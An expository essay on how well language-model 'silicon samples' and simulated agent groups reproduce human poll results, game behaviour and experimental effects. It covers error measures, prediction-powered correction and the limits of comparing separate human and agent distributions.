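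The results of Morris and colleagues seem to be strong evidence that language models match average opinions better on familiar topics. Their error was 2.1 points on approval of Trump and 1.8 on voting intentions for Congress, about what a second poll of 1,000 people would give. It rose to 11.0 points on a choice between tax cuts and social spending, and to 12.8 on how much people had heard about an American military strike in Venezuela. In their earlier test of 52 questions on subjects from health care to technology, the error averaged 14.5 points. Morris and colleagues work for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, so they have a commercial interest in finding large errors, though not in the two small ones.

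Even those successes tested less than a current poll does, because the human figures came from interviews pooled over about ten months and the model did not have to follow any change in opinion. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), approval of Trump fell from 37 to 34% among people between January and April 2026 but stayed at 46% among their twins. Most of the error was among Republicans, 69% of whom approved in April, compared with 88% of their twins. Giving each twin the most likely answer would produce this kind of error, because a typical Republican is more likely than not to approve. The twins were no more accurate on the more than 120 questions in the three surveys that had appeared in earlier polls, where the average error was 12 points, the same as overall.

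Elections are another familiar topic, but models cannot have read the results in advance. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the same researchers had GPT-6 Sol estimate voting intentions in 14 Senate races five weeks before the vote. The synthetic polls typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day (both are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight). The synthetic polls picked 9 of the 14 winners and the polling averages picked 10. This is weak evidence that human polls are better, because it covers few races in a single year and uses preliminary returns, but it doesn't support replacing them. The synthetic polls also depended on human data, since the researchers matched their personas to the 2024 results and to a survey of party membership.

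Opus put the four abortion answers in the right order, even though every share was wrong. GPT-5.1, with the same profiles, made "illegal in most cases" the most common answer, although most people want abortion to be legal in all or most cases. But most of Opus's twins slept five or six hours a night, while most people sleep seven to nine. Rankings of groups are no more reliable in general, since half or more of Chen and colleagues' comparisons led to the wrong choice. They were more accurate in the Senate test, where the synthetic differences between groups of voters were too small but correlated at 0.79 with those in a large voter survey. A ranking from a silicon sample is thus a reasonable first guess, but a pollster needs human answers to check it.

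### What a measured match supports

A comparison of shares supports a claim about a particular population, on questions like those the researchers checked, with the error they measured. For the Pew study, the claim is that twins built this way, with Claude Opus 4.6 answering for them, estimated the views of American adults in early 2026, on mostly political questions, with an average error of about 12 points. An error of 2 points would have made the claim far more useful, but it would still have applied only to that population and to similar questions.

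Suppose a company uses the same method on a new question of this kind and finds that 58% of twins support a proposal. An error of 12 points would put the true figure at 46% or 70%, so the company does not know whether most people are in favor. On more than a quarter of questions, the average error was over 15 points. The company should expect a larger error if it wants the figure for Republicans, and it has to measure the error again if it switches to another model. Adding twins won't help, since Morris and colleagues' average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7 when they went from 500 personas to 5,000.

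## Matching the variety among people and the rules they follow

A poll takes one answer to each question from each person. When people act many times and see what others do, a model has to match more than the share of people who choose each option. Some people are consistently more generous or more cautious than others, and many adjust to the behavior of those around them. Both patterns matter when researchers simulate groups with language models, because what happens in a group depends on who is in it and how they react to one another.

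### One average, many populations

Suppose 1,000 people play the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, and in each round about half of them cooperate. A chart of cooperation over time shows a flat line at about 50%. The population could be 500 people who always cooperate and 500 who never do, or 1,000 people who each toss a coin before every round to decide. The average cooperation in each round would differ between these two populations by only a percentage point or two.

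The difference appears when researchers calculate each person's cooperation rate over the ten rounds. In the first population every rate is either 1 or 0, and the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is 0.50. Among the coin tossers it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 0.16. A few of them get eight heads and look cooperative, but they are no more likely than the other coin tossers to cooperate in the next ten rounds.

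A short formula separates lasting differences from chance. Let μ be the average probability of cooperating, V the variance of that probability from person to person, and T the number of rounds. If each person's choices are otherwise independent, then

variance of individual rates = V + (μ(1 − μ) − V) / T

The first term comes from lasting differences between people, while the second comes from chance and shrinks with more rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the coin tossers' standard deviation would fall to about 0.016, while that of the first population would stay at 0.50. To interpret a spread in individual rates, one therefore needs to know how much of it chance would produce over the same number of rounds.

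Populations can also differ in the rules people follow. In a population of 500 pairs, for example, each player might copy what their partner did in the previous round, with one partner starting by cooperating and the other by defecting. Everyone then alternates, so average cooperation is again 50% in every round, and every individual rate is exactly 0.5. If a researcher replaces one partner in each pair with someone who always defects, the copiers soon stop cooperating, whereas coin tossers would still cooperate about half the time.

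In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) needed such planted players to interpret an experiment on people. They arranged groups of 24 people in five networks and found that the network had no significant effect on average contributions. This could mean that people were not responding to their neighbors' contributions, or that they were responding but cooperation did not reinforce itself between neighbors. To distinguish these explanations, Suri and Watts ran two further series of games with artificial players who gave everything or nothing.

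### Students and agents on the same networks

*Gender Differences in Cooperation* (Molina, Giménez-Nadal and colleagues, 2013) provides an unusually detailed human benchmark. It describes a Spanish experiment from December 2011 in which 1,229 high school students played a prisoner's dilemma for real money. The organizers placed 625 of them on a lattice, a grid in which everyone has four neighbors, and 604 on a heterogeneous network, in which students had between 2 and 16 neighbors. In each round, a student chose one action towards all neighbors. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. The students played 51 rounds with the same neighbors and then 59 rounds in which their neighbors changed every time.

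Cooperation fell from at least half of the students to about a third on both networks, although in theory the heterogeneous network should have promoted it. Gracia-Lázaro (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, explains this by the mixture of players. Some cooperate, some defect, and some are "moody conditional cooperators". Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues (2016), in *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior*, define these as people who respond to how much others cooperate, but only if they have cooperated themselves. With such a mixture, the shape of the network does not affect the level of cooperation.

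In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) replaced the students with language models and kept the same networks, payoffs and numbers of rounds. All the agents in a network ran on the same model. In the prompt, the researchers told each agent that its neighbors were human and instructed it to maximize its earnings. They called the two actions "green" and "brown" to make the model less likely to recognize the game. After each round, each agent received its own and its neighbors' choices and payoffs.

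Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first tried nine open-weight models (which anyone can download) on the lattice. Cooperation differed markedly between models, and the researchers kept the one closest to the human average, a version of Meta's Llama 4. Because they chose it for its fit to that average, the fit is weaker evidence than it would be for a model chosen in advance. Like the students, the Llama agents cooperated less after the first rounds and then leveled off, and the shape of the network made little difference. The simulated cooperation rate was typically about 10 percentage points off in any one round, and averaging 20 simulations did not reduce this error.

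The table gives the mean and the standard deviation of the individual cooperation rates.

| Network and neighbors | Students: mean | Students: spread | Agents: mean | Agents: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 0.368 | 0.170 | 0.291 | 0.069 |
| Heterogeneous, fixed | 0.405 | 0.158 | 0.314 | 0.148 |
| Lattice, changing | 0.292 | 0.209 | 0.238 | 0.047 |
| Heterogeneous, changing | 0.322 | 0.209 | 0.361 | 0.089 |

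If all the players in a group tossed the same biased coin, their spread would be about 0.06 or 0.07 in every row. This rough estimate comes from the formula above, not from the study, and ignores the players' reactions to each other. On the lattice with fixed neighbors, the agents' spread is 0.069, barely more than the 0.064 expected by chance at their average. The students' spread is two and a half times the 0.068 expected by chance at their average. Solving the formula for V gives lasting differences with a standard deviation of about 0.16 among the students and 0.03 among the agents.

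The differences among the students seem to come mostly from the students themselves, although habits from the first phase may have contributed. Neighbors could explain some of this variety, since a person surrounded by defectors may give up on cooperating. But the students varied even more when their neighbors changed every round, which evens out who gets which neighbors.

The agents had little to make them differ, since they shared one model and one persona, a high school student, and all had four neighbors on the lattice. On the heterogeneous network with fixed neighbors, where their positions differed, they varied about as much as the students. But the students varied about as much on both networks, so the agents' variation probably had a different cause. Adding the player's sex to the persona or giving the agents random temperatures between 0 and 2 hardly changed the results, and agents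 run on a second model, Qwen3 32B, also varied too little.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made their own comparison with chance, using simulated coin tossers who had the students' average cooperation rate. On the lattice with fixed neighbors, the Wasserstein distance between these coin tossers and the students was 0.085. They conclude that chance can largely explain the students' variety there. That doesn't follow, because two groups of 625 such coin tossers would typically be less than 0.01 apart. The agents were further from the students, at 0.101. In three of the four settings the coin tossers came closer to the students than the agents did, helped by having the right average. (This measure compares two sorted lists of rates, so it leaves open which agent would stand for which student.)

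### The response to neighbors

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared rules by estimating how likely a player was to cooperate, given the player's own last choice and the share of neighbors who had just cooperated. On the lattice with fixed neighbors, the agents' probabilities typically differed from the students' by 40 percentage points after cooperating and by 24 after defecting. On the heterogeneous network, the differences were 36 and 18 points. The agents' probability of cooperating often changed more steeply with the share of cooperating neighbors than the students' did, and for lattice agents that had just defected, it changed in the opposite direction.

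A simpler statistic, how often players repeated their previous choice, shows the same mismatch. The rate was 64% for students on the lattice and 58% for agents. Together with the average cooperation rates, these figures imply that students cooperated about 51% of the time after cooperating and 28% after defecting, while agents cooperated about 28% of the time after cooperating and 30% after defecting. These estimates are also rough, but the contrast is large. Students were much more likely to cooperate if they had just cooperated, while an agent's last choice made almost no difference on average.

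Some of the students may have played at random, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also replaced part of the lattice agents with players who tossed a fair coin. They present this as an exploration, not as a way to make the model human-like, and the results support that caution. The cooperation curve fitted best with 60% random players, whose choices did not depend on the game. Its typical error fell from about 10 points to 5, and the distance between the individual rates fell from 0.101 to 0.039. The error after cooperating dropped from 40 points to 6, because the students happened to cooperate again about half the time, as a coin toss would. The error after defecting was still 14 points.

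### Groups that start like people

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested whether groups of agents change over time as human groups do. It covered twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In a public goods game, four agents received 20 points in each of ten rounds and decided how much to put into a common pool. Human groups start by contributing about half of their points and end at about 15%. A model counted as matching if its average was reliably within 10 percentage points of the human figure.

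Of the eleven models with enough data, eight matched the human starting point, but none matched the human end point. Seven gave more in the last round than in the first, three gave the same, and one gave less. The one that gave less had started at 15%, which didn't match the human starting point, so no model started where people do and then declined as they do. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two agents, cooperation declined in three of the twelve models. No model's overall cooperation rate was within the human range of 20 to 50%.

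In the first round nobody has seen what the others gave, so a model can match people's contributions without responding to others as people do. Later contributions depend on those responses, and human ones decline partly because many people give only as long as others give. When Bin Tareaf ran a simple program that follows this rule in the same game, its contributions fell from 48% to 7%, much as human ones do. Teo found the same gap between people and models in a similar game with the Qwen 2.5 family, where contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size.

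Some models also reacted differently from people to a change in the rules of the game. In the human experiment that Bin Tareaf used for comparison, contributions rose when players could pay to fine one another. The same option lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with enough data. Contributions tended to fall furthest in the models that spent the most on fines.

A simulated group may reach the same outcome as human groups through a different process. In a naming game, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each proposed one of ten names, trying to agree. Human groups settle on a shared name over many such meetings, and agents from ten models also settled on one. But in the five models whose records Bin Tareaf examined closely, the agents agreed in all of the first twenty meetings, while random choices would match in one meeting out of ten. All the agents in each group ran on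 the same model, so they favored the same name from the start. Shuffling the list for each agent slowed them down, from 50 meetings to between 75 and 129, but they still all chose the same name.

Bin Tareaf did not test the most capable models, so these results don't show how those models behave. The comparison is also limited because the human figures are averages, mostly from university students in Europe, North America and Israel.

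### Compromise without reciprocity

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared how partners with different attitudes to risk adjust to each other. The human sample was 764 people who had played a foraging game. In each trial, a player picked one of nine locations. Locations further out offered a larger reward but a greater risk that a predator would catch the player. After 120 trials alone, the players did 60 trials in pairs. Each partner chose separately, the pair foraged at the midpoint of the two choices, and they shared the outcome equally.

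Okada and colleagues gave the same task to 800 agents, all run by Llama 3.3 70B. In both human and simulated pairs, the cautious partner moved outwards and the bold one moved back, so they ended closer together. But people and agents behaved differently from trial to trial. People moved more when they were further from their partner, and they tended to move towards a partner who had just moved towards them. The agents' response to distance was about a fifth as strong, and the researchers could not detect any reciprocity among them.

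The averages don't show this because two partners can end up closer together without responding to each other's moves. For example, each might shift once towards the middle and stay there. If one partner later became bolder, a person would probably follow, but such an agent would not. The averages did show one difference between agents and people. The cautious agents moved further towards their partners than the bold ones did, while among people the bold moved further.

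This study also shows how easily researchers can produce variety in a simulated group. Without personas, the standard deviation of the agents' average locations in the later solo trials was 0.70, compared with 1.36 among people. Okada and colleagues therefore gave each agent a risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking persona, which raised the standard deviation to 1.89, above the human figure. By a rough calculation from the published group figures, differences between the three personas accounted for nearly nine tenths of the variance. The agents thus formed three tight clusters, whose positions and sizes followed from the researchers' choices. More carefully chosen personas could have matched the human figure exactly without showing that the agents were the same kinds of players as the people.

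### When the outcome is enough

Agreement in a collective outcome is therefore no evidence that a simulated group contains the same kinds of people as the human one, or that its members follow the same rules. Some users need only the collective outcome. A bus company deciding how many seats to provide on an ordinary Monday can work with the total number of passengers, whether the same half of the town travels every week or everyone travels every other week. But the number of season tickets it can sell depends on which of these patterns people follow.

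Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept this reply within limits. They write that an aggregate match may be informative for someone who wants only to predict a particular group-level result in conditions much like those of the human experiment. They consider the variety among people and their decision rules essential for questions about how individuals respond to incentives or interventions. The reply holds, then, if the user wants a quantity that researchers have already compared with human data and nothing that people react to has changed since that comparison.

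The prompt is one of the conditions of a simulation. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two prisoner's dilemma actions in the prompt, one model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points, although the game was the same.

The Spanish experiment shows how a fairly small change in the game can make a forecast wrong. On the heterogeneous network, the students' average cooperation fell from 40.5 to 32.2% when their neighbors began to change every round, while the agents' rose from 31.4 to 36.1%. Part of the students' decline may reflect experience, since they had already played 51 rounds, but anyone relying on the agents to predict the effect would have expected cooperation to rise.

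Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, found a similar reversal when they compared five small models with an earlier experiment on pairs of people. People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and in 28.5% when the partner changed. Microsoft's Phi-mini cooperated in 28% of rounds with a fixed partner and in 50% when the partner changed. These rates are close to the two human ones, so a reader who saw all four without labels could mistake them for a good match. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions. The study is small, with 100 rounds for each model and version.

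## Predicting average experimental effects, and the checks a population claim needs

Researchers who want to know what would change people's answers run experiments. Suppose half of a human sample, picked at random, reads a message in favor of a carbon tax, while the other half reads nothing. If 46% of the readers support the tax and 40% of the others do, the message seems to have raised support by 6 percentage points. This difference is an estimate of the average treatment effect, the amount by which a treatment (here the message) changes the average answer in a population. Write Y(1) for the answer a person would give after the treatment and Y(0) for the answer the same person would give without it. Then

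ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over the population. No one gives both answers, because each person either reads the message or doesn't. But random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference between the group averages estimates the ATE.

### Right differences from wrong levels

To predict an effect with a language model, researchers run the same personas in both conditions and subtract one average from the other. Suppose the model puts support for the tax at 60% without the message and 66% with it. Both levels are 20 points too high, a worse miss than the average of about 12 points in the Pew study, yet the predicted effect of 6 points is exactly right. An error that is the same in both conditions disappears in the subtraction. If e₁ is the model's error with the message and e₀ its error without it, then

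predicted effect − true effect = e₁ − e₀

The reverse also happens, where a model estimates levels of support accurately but misjudges the effect of a message. A model that puts support at 41% without the message and 44% with it is within 2 points of the true figure both times, but predicts only half of the true effect. A model's accuracy in predicting poll results is therefore weak evidence of how well it predicts effects, and researchers have to test the two separately.

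### Seventy experiments on Americans

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples. The experiments measured 469 effects and included 119,330 people. The original researchers had preregistered all of them, recording their plans in advance. GPT-4 received each experiment's materials and descriptions of fictional participants, including their age, education, party and ideology, and simulated the participants' responses.

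The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. A 2024 version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for 476 effects. The 2026 version also reported high correlations for several open-weight models, and for experiments whose results GPT-4 could not have memorized because nobody had published or posted them by the time its training data ended.

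However, the predicted effects were too large. Bickley (2026), an economics researcher at the Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the study, says they were typically about double the real effects. Predictions can be too large and still correlate highly with the real effects. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 4 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1, and someone who only wants the best of the three would still choose correctly. But if a campaign has to gain 3 points to be worth its cost, a prediction of 5 points would wrongly justify running it, because the real effect would likely be 2.5.

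Halving every prediction would help, but researchers needed human results to find that factor, and it may differ in other kinds of experiments. People who forecast these effects also exaggerate them, according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* (2026) in the German newspaper taz. Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

Accuracy was lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies, which test many treatments on the same outcome. The model predicted their 606 effects about as well as pooled expert forecasters did. Accuracy may have dropped partly because the task is harder, since telling apart a dozen similar appeals for vaccination takes more precision than telling a strong treatment from a weak one in an unrelated study.

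Predictions of how an effect differs between groups were also weak. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, note that the 2024 version found low correlations for differences by gender or ethnicity, and for field experiments. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, found a similar gap when they repeated more than 150 published experiments in psychology and management. *The AI interviewer* reports that in an early round, GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. A campaign can therefore rely on such predictions more when choosing the best message overall than when choosing a different message for each group.

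### Stock, queues and forecasts

In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) tested eleven models on nine published experiments in operations management, the study of how firms handle things like stock, orders and queues. The models included GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. A model passed an experiment if its runs showed the same effects as people's choices, in the same direction and with statistical significance.

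The two largest Qwen models did best, passing seven experiments each, while the smallest Llama model passed one. Together, the models passed in 54 of 99 attempts. They passed in 37 of 55 attempts at experiments where each participant decides alone, but in 17 of 44 where participants respond to one another.

One forecasting experiment shows that passing required less than it may seem to. Participants predicted the next day's demand for a product, and the researchers measured how far each forecast moved towards the latest figure, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way). The best response is 0 in a stable market, where the latest change is only noise, and 0.94 in an unstable one.

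| | Stable market | Unstable market | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Llama's difference was close to the human one, even though both of its levels were well below the human levels. The other three models in the table showed between a third and just over half of the human difference. All eleven models still passed, because the hypotheses were only that forecasters react too much in a stable market and too little in an unstable one.

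The requirement of statistical significance is also easier to meet with a model's answers than with people's. Significance depends on the size of an effect relative to the spread of the answers. If a model's answers vary a third as much as people's, an effect a third as large can reach significance with the same number of observations.

The models' answers often varied too little. In a task about ordering a high-profit product, people's orders covered a wide range, while those of four strong models clustered on a few values. In four of the nine experiments, the mismatch in spread made up more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance between Llama 3.3 70B's answers and people's. A firm that used such runs to plan its warehouses would learn which way a new payment scheme shifts orders, but it would underestimate how often very large orders arrive.

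No model reproduced the human pattern in an experiment on queues. In one condition, some buyers might know whether a product was good, and the others could infer from a longer wait that informed buyers wanted it. When informed buyers might be present, the purchase rate of DeepSeek-V3's uninformed buyers at a three-week wait rose from 0.7% to 89.1%, but at the shortest wait they still bought nearly every time. GPT-4's purchase rate at the shortest wait fell from 100% to 11.7%, as the human pattern would suggest, but long waits put its buyers off whether or not anyone was informed. Each model showed only half of the human response, so someone who tested only one kind of wait could have reported a success.

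### Single attributes and whole profiles

Political scientists use conjoint experiments to study how people weigh several considerations at once. Respondents choose between two profiles, such as two candidates for office, whose attributes the researchers combine at random. The effect of an attribute is the change in the probability of choosing a profile when that attribute changes, averaged over all combinations of the other attributes.

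Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, repeated six published conjoint studies, covering 13 experimental setups, on five inexpensive models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each simulated respondent had the demographic details of a real respondent and saw the same profiles. The researchers first compared how often each attribute occurred in the profiles people chose and in those the models chose. All five models passed this test in all 13 setups.

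That success is weak evidence, because choosing profiles by coin toss would often pass too. The limit was 0.3 on the Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose an attribute has two equally common versions and people choose the profile with the first one 80% of the time. Coin tosses would choose it about 50% of the time, and the distance between an 80/20 split and a 50/50 split is only about 0.23. The researchers also required a high correlation between the human and simulated shares. That is less demanding than it sounds, because a version that appears in more profiles will turn up in more of the chosen ones even if the choices are random.

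A model can match people's choices on each attribute separately and still combine the attributes differently. If half of the candidates that people choose are young lawyers and half are old farmers, a model that chooses young farmers and old lawyers in equal numbers has the right share of young candidates and the right share of lawyers, but it never chooses a young lawyer or an old farmer. In three of the six studies, the profiles chosen by every model differed detectably from those chosen by people. In one study no model's did, and in the other two the result depended on the model or the temperature. There were so many possible profiles that the test could have missed real differences. No model passed the test of matching individual respondents' choices in any setup.

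The direction of the effects was usually right in most comparisons within a study, but their size was often wrong. The typical error was frequently above 5 percentage points, the median effect in a set of 15 highly cited conjoint experiments. An error of that size can make an ordinary effect look twice as large or disappear. These results are consistent with those of Ashokkumar and colleagues, who also found directions more reliable than sizes, but they show that a high correlation in one kind of experiment does not carry over to another.

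### Checks on a population claim

A claim about a population can fail even after a good match with human data, and the wording of the prompt is one possible cause. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, people run a shop and order more stock when they finance it themselves than when their customers do. Llama 3.3 70B ordered 9.2 units on average when it financed the stock itself and 7.9 when customers did. When the researchers added a sentence asking for its reasoning first, the averages became 10.0 and 9.5. Both were closer to the human averages, and the model still ordered more when it financed the stock itself, but the difference shrank from 1.3 units to 0.5. The order of the options can matter as much, as in the prisoner's dilemma where swapping the two actions changed one model's cooperation by 58 points. Researchers can detect both problems by repeating the study with several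 reasonable wordings and orders. If the estimates differ by more than random sampling explains, the margin of error from any single prompt is too small.

Trying several models and reporting the best one makes a method look more accurate than it is. In eight of the nine operations-management experiments, at least one model passed. A researcher who reported only the best model for each experiment could claim eight successes, although the average model passed about five. The same could happen with polls, since GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.6 did best on different questions in the Pew study.

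This failure appears as a drop in accuracy on data not used to make the choice. Liang describes the standard remedy in machine learning, which is to compare the candidates on one set of data and keep another set for the final test. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built personas from people's behavior in earlier games and selected the features that most improved the predictions. They then went further than the standard remedy by testing the selection, unchanged, on different participants in games with different rules. The selected personas still matched the human distributions better than using no persona. But personas from one type of game sometimes made predictions for another type less accurate than using no persona, so the final test has to resemble the situation that the claim is about.

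A claim also applies only to the model version that the researchers tested. In *Can Large Language Models Help Predict Results From a Complex Behavioural Science Study?* (2024), forecasts from GPT-4 correlated at 0.89 with the real effects, while those from its predecessor GPT-3.5 correlated at 0.07. Newer versions may not improve on every task, and companies can change or withdraw a version without notice. During the review of *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action across 125 countries?*, Anthropic retired one of the models in the study, and the researchers had to use its successor for an additional test. A changed version gives different answers to the same prompt. Researchers can detect this by recording the exact version and regularly rerunning a fixed set of questions for which they have human answers. With an open-weight model, they can avoid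 the problem by keeping a copy.

If a study was in the training data, a model may reproduce its result without being able to predict a new one. A sign of this is lower accuracy on studies published after the training data ended, or on famous experiments whose names, numbers and labels have been changed. Hung and colleagues repeated well-known studies, so they treat their scores as an upper limit on what the models can do. The results for unpublished experiments in the archive of Ashokkumar and colleagues suggest that models can do more than reproduce results from their training data. Lehr and colleagues (2024), however, found that ChatGPT had little success in predicting highly novel data. Both findings can be true, because an unpublished experiment may still resemble dozens of published ones. The first finding therefore gives a company with an ordinary question about persuasion more reason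 to trust a model's predictions than it gives a scientist looking for an effect nobody has seen before.

The human sample may also differ from the population the claim is about. Suppose a model is right about graduates but puts support for a policy 10 points too high among everyone else. Its average error is 2 points in a test sample with 80% graduates, but 6 points in a population with 40% graduates. Researchers can anticipate this if they calculate the error for each group separately, as long as every group is in the sample. Ashokkumar and colleagues found somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican samples, so the accuracy they report for Americans depends on which Americans were sampled. They did not measure the error for other countries. La Nueva España's *Inteligencia artificial y encuestas electorales* (2026) suggests that a party could ask a language model which of two slogans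 would get the stronger reaction. That may work in Spain, but the experiments behind the suggestion had only American participants.

### Correcting a simulated sample with a human one

If researchers have some human answers to the question they want to settle, they can measure the model's error and subtract it. This method, called prediction-powered inference, combines many predictions with a smaller number of real answers.

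Suppose a model predicts how likely each of 10,000 people is to support a proposal, and the predictions average 0.62. The researchers pick 500 of these people at random and ask them. For those 500, the predictions average 0.60, but only 52% say yes, which is an average answer of 0.52. The predictions for these people are therefore 0.08 too high on average. Because the 500 are a random selection, 0.08 is also the best estimate of the average error for all 10,000:

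corrected estimate = 0.62 + (0.52 − 0.60) = 0.54

The same sum can be written as 0.52 + (0.62 − 0.60). The human answers give the starting level of 0.52, and the model's predictions add 0.02 because they suggest that the 500 happen to be slightly less favorable than the whole group.

The gain is in precision. The 500 answers alone have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. The 10,000 predictions alone appear to have a tiny one. If their standard deviation is 0.3, the usual formula gives 0.6 points, but around an average that is probably about 8 points too high. For the corrected estimate, the variance is approximately

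variance = (variance of the predictions) / 10,000 + (variance of the errors) / 500

where an error is the difference between a person's answer and the prediction for that person. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the answers themselves, the margin is about 3.6 points. That is what a survey of about 760 people would give, so the model has saved the researchers some 260 interviews. Adding more predictions would achieve almost nothing, since nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 people.

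Poor predictions don't bias the result, but they can make it less precise. If the predictions varied just as much but had no relation to the answers, the errors would vary more than the answers do, and the margin would grow to about 5.1 points. The researchers would have done better to ignore the model. A weight, λ, guards against this:

corrected estimate = 0.52 + λ × (0.62 − 0.60)

Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, and λ = 0 gives the human average alone. Researchers can use the 500 pairs of answers and predictions to choose the value in between that gives the smallest margin. If real people took part in both conditions of an experiment, they can correct the average in each condition and then subtract one from the other, which removes the exaggeration that Ashokkumar and colleagues found. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026)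 work out when several estimators of this kind improve precision, and offer software that helps researchers divide a budget between human answers and predictions.

With the human sample, the method doesn't require the model to be accurate. It does require that the 500 people are a random sample of the population, or that the researchers can weight them to resemble one, and that the same model and prompt produced all the predictions. If the 500 are all students, the correction removes the model's average error about students, which may differ from its error about other people.

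The result is still a population average, so an average effect corrected in this way doesn't show how much the effect varies from person to person. Very different errors about individuals can also produce the same correction. Suppose the model guesses yes or no for each of the 500 people. It guesses yes for 300, and 260 actually say yes. It could be wrong about as few as 40 people, if its only mistakes are people it guessed as yes who say no. It could also be wrong about 440, if all 200 people it guessed as no say yes and only 60 of the other 300 do. The corrected estimate is 0.54 in both cases. The researchers have a guess and an answer for each of the 500, so they could tell the cases apart by comparing the two person by person.

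## Why two separate sets of answers cannot show what happened to one person

Suppose 1,000 people have 10 dollars each, and 600 keep everything while 400 give away 5 dollars. Each person's AI agent then divides another 10 dollars, and the agents' choices split in the same way. Bar charts of the people's choices and the agents' choices would be identical, but they wouldn't show whether the 600 agents that kept everything belong to the 600 people who did.

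The argument has four steps:

1. Whether someone's preference survived depends on a pair of choices, the one that the person would make and the one that their own agent made.
2. A human sample and a separate set of model runs give only the two marginal distributions, meaning how often each choice occurs among the people and how often it occurs among the agents.
3. The same two marginal distributions fit many joint distributions, meaning how often each pair of choices (a person's and their agent's) occurs together.
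4. The two sets of answers therefore leave open how many people's preferences survived, and whose.

Any standard for whether a preference survives has to compare a particular person with that person's agent, so using a different standard in the first step would still require a pair. The third step only involves arithmetic.

### The same totals from different pairs

A stands for keeping everything and B for giving away 5 dollars. The table shows three ways the 1,000 people and their agents could form pairs.

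| Person's choice, agent's choice | Every agent matches | Choices unrelated | Fewest possible matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 600 | 360 | 200 |
| A, B | 0 | 240 | 400 |
| B, A | 0 | 240 | 400 |
| B, B | 400 | 160 | 0 |
| Pairs that agree | 1,000 | 520 | 200 |

In all three columns, 600 people and 600 agents choose A. To see why nothing outside this range is possible, let p be the share of people who choose A, q the share of agents that do, and a the share of pairs in which both do. The other three shares follow from these:

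- person A, agent B: p − a
- person B, agent A: q − a
- both B: 1 − p − q + a

No share can be negative, which limits a on both sides:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ a ≤ min(p, q)

The share of pairs that agree is a plus the share in which both choose B:

agreement = 1 − p − q + 2a

When p and q are both 0.6, 600 of the 1,000 people and 600 of the 1,000 agents chose A. Those 1,200 choices are spread over only 1,000 pairs, so at least 200 pairs must have A on both sides, and at most 600 can. That puts a between 0.2 and 0.6, and agreement between 20% and 100%. If the agents' choices are unrelated to the people's, a is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and agreement is 52%.

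Statisticians call the limits on a joint distribution with known marginals the Fréchet-Höffding bounds. Djebbari and Smith (2008) point out in *Heterogeneous impacts in PROGRESA* that these bounds capture everything the marginals reveal about the joint distribution. A cleverer analysis of the same two charts therefore can't narrow the range, and neither can more data. With a million people and a million agents, researchers would know both totals almost exactly, but agreement could still be anywhere from 20 to 100%.

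In the first column, every agent matches its principal. If a fault in the company's records then gave each person a randomly chosen agent that belonged to someone else, agreement would fall to about 52%, and nearly half the people would no longer get their own choice. The agents' choices would not change, so there would still be 600 that kept everything. The average, the spread, all the distances between distributions and the pairing test that Mei and colleagues used would also give the same results, because they depend only on the two lists of choices. A researcher who had only those lists would therefore have to reach the same conclusion before and after the mix-up.

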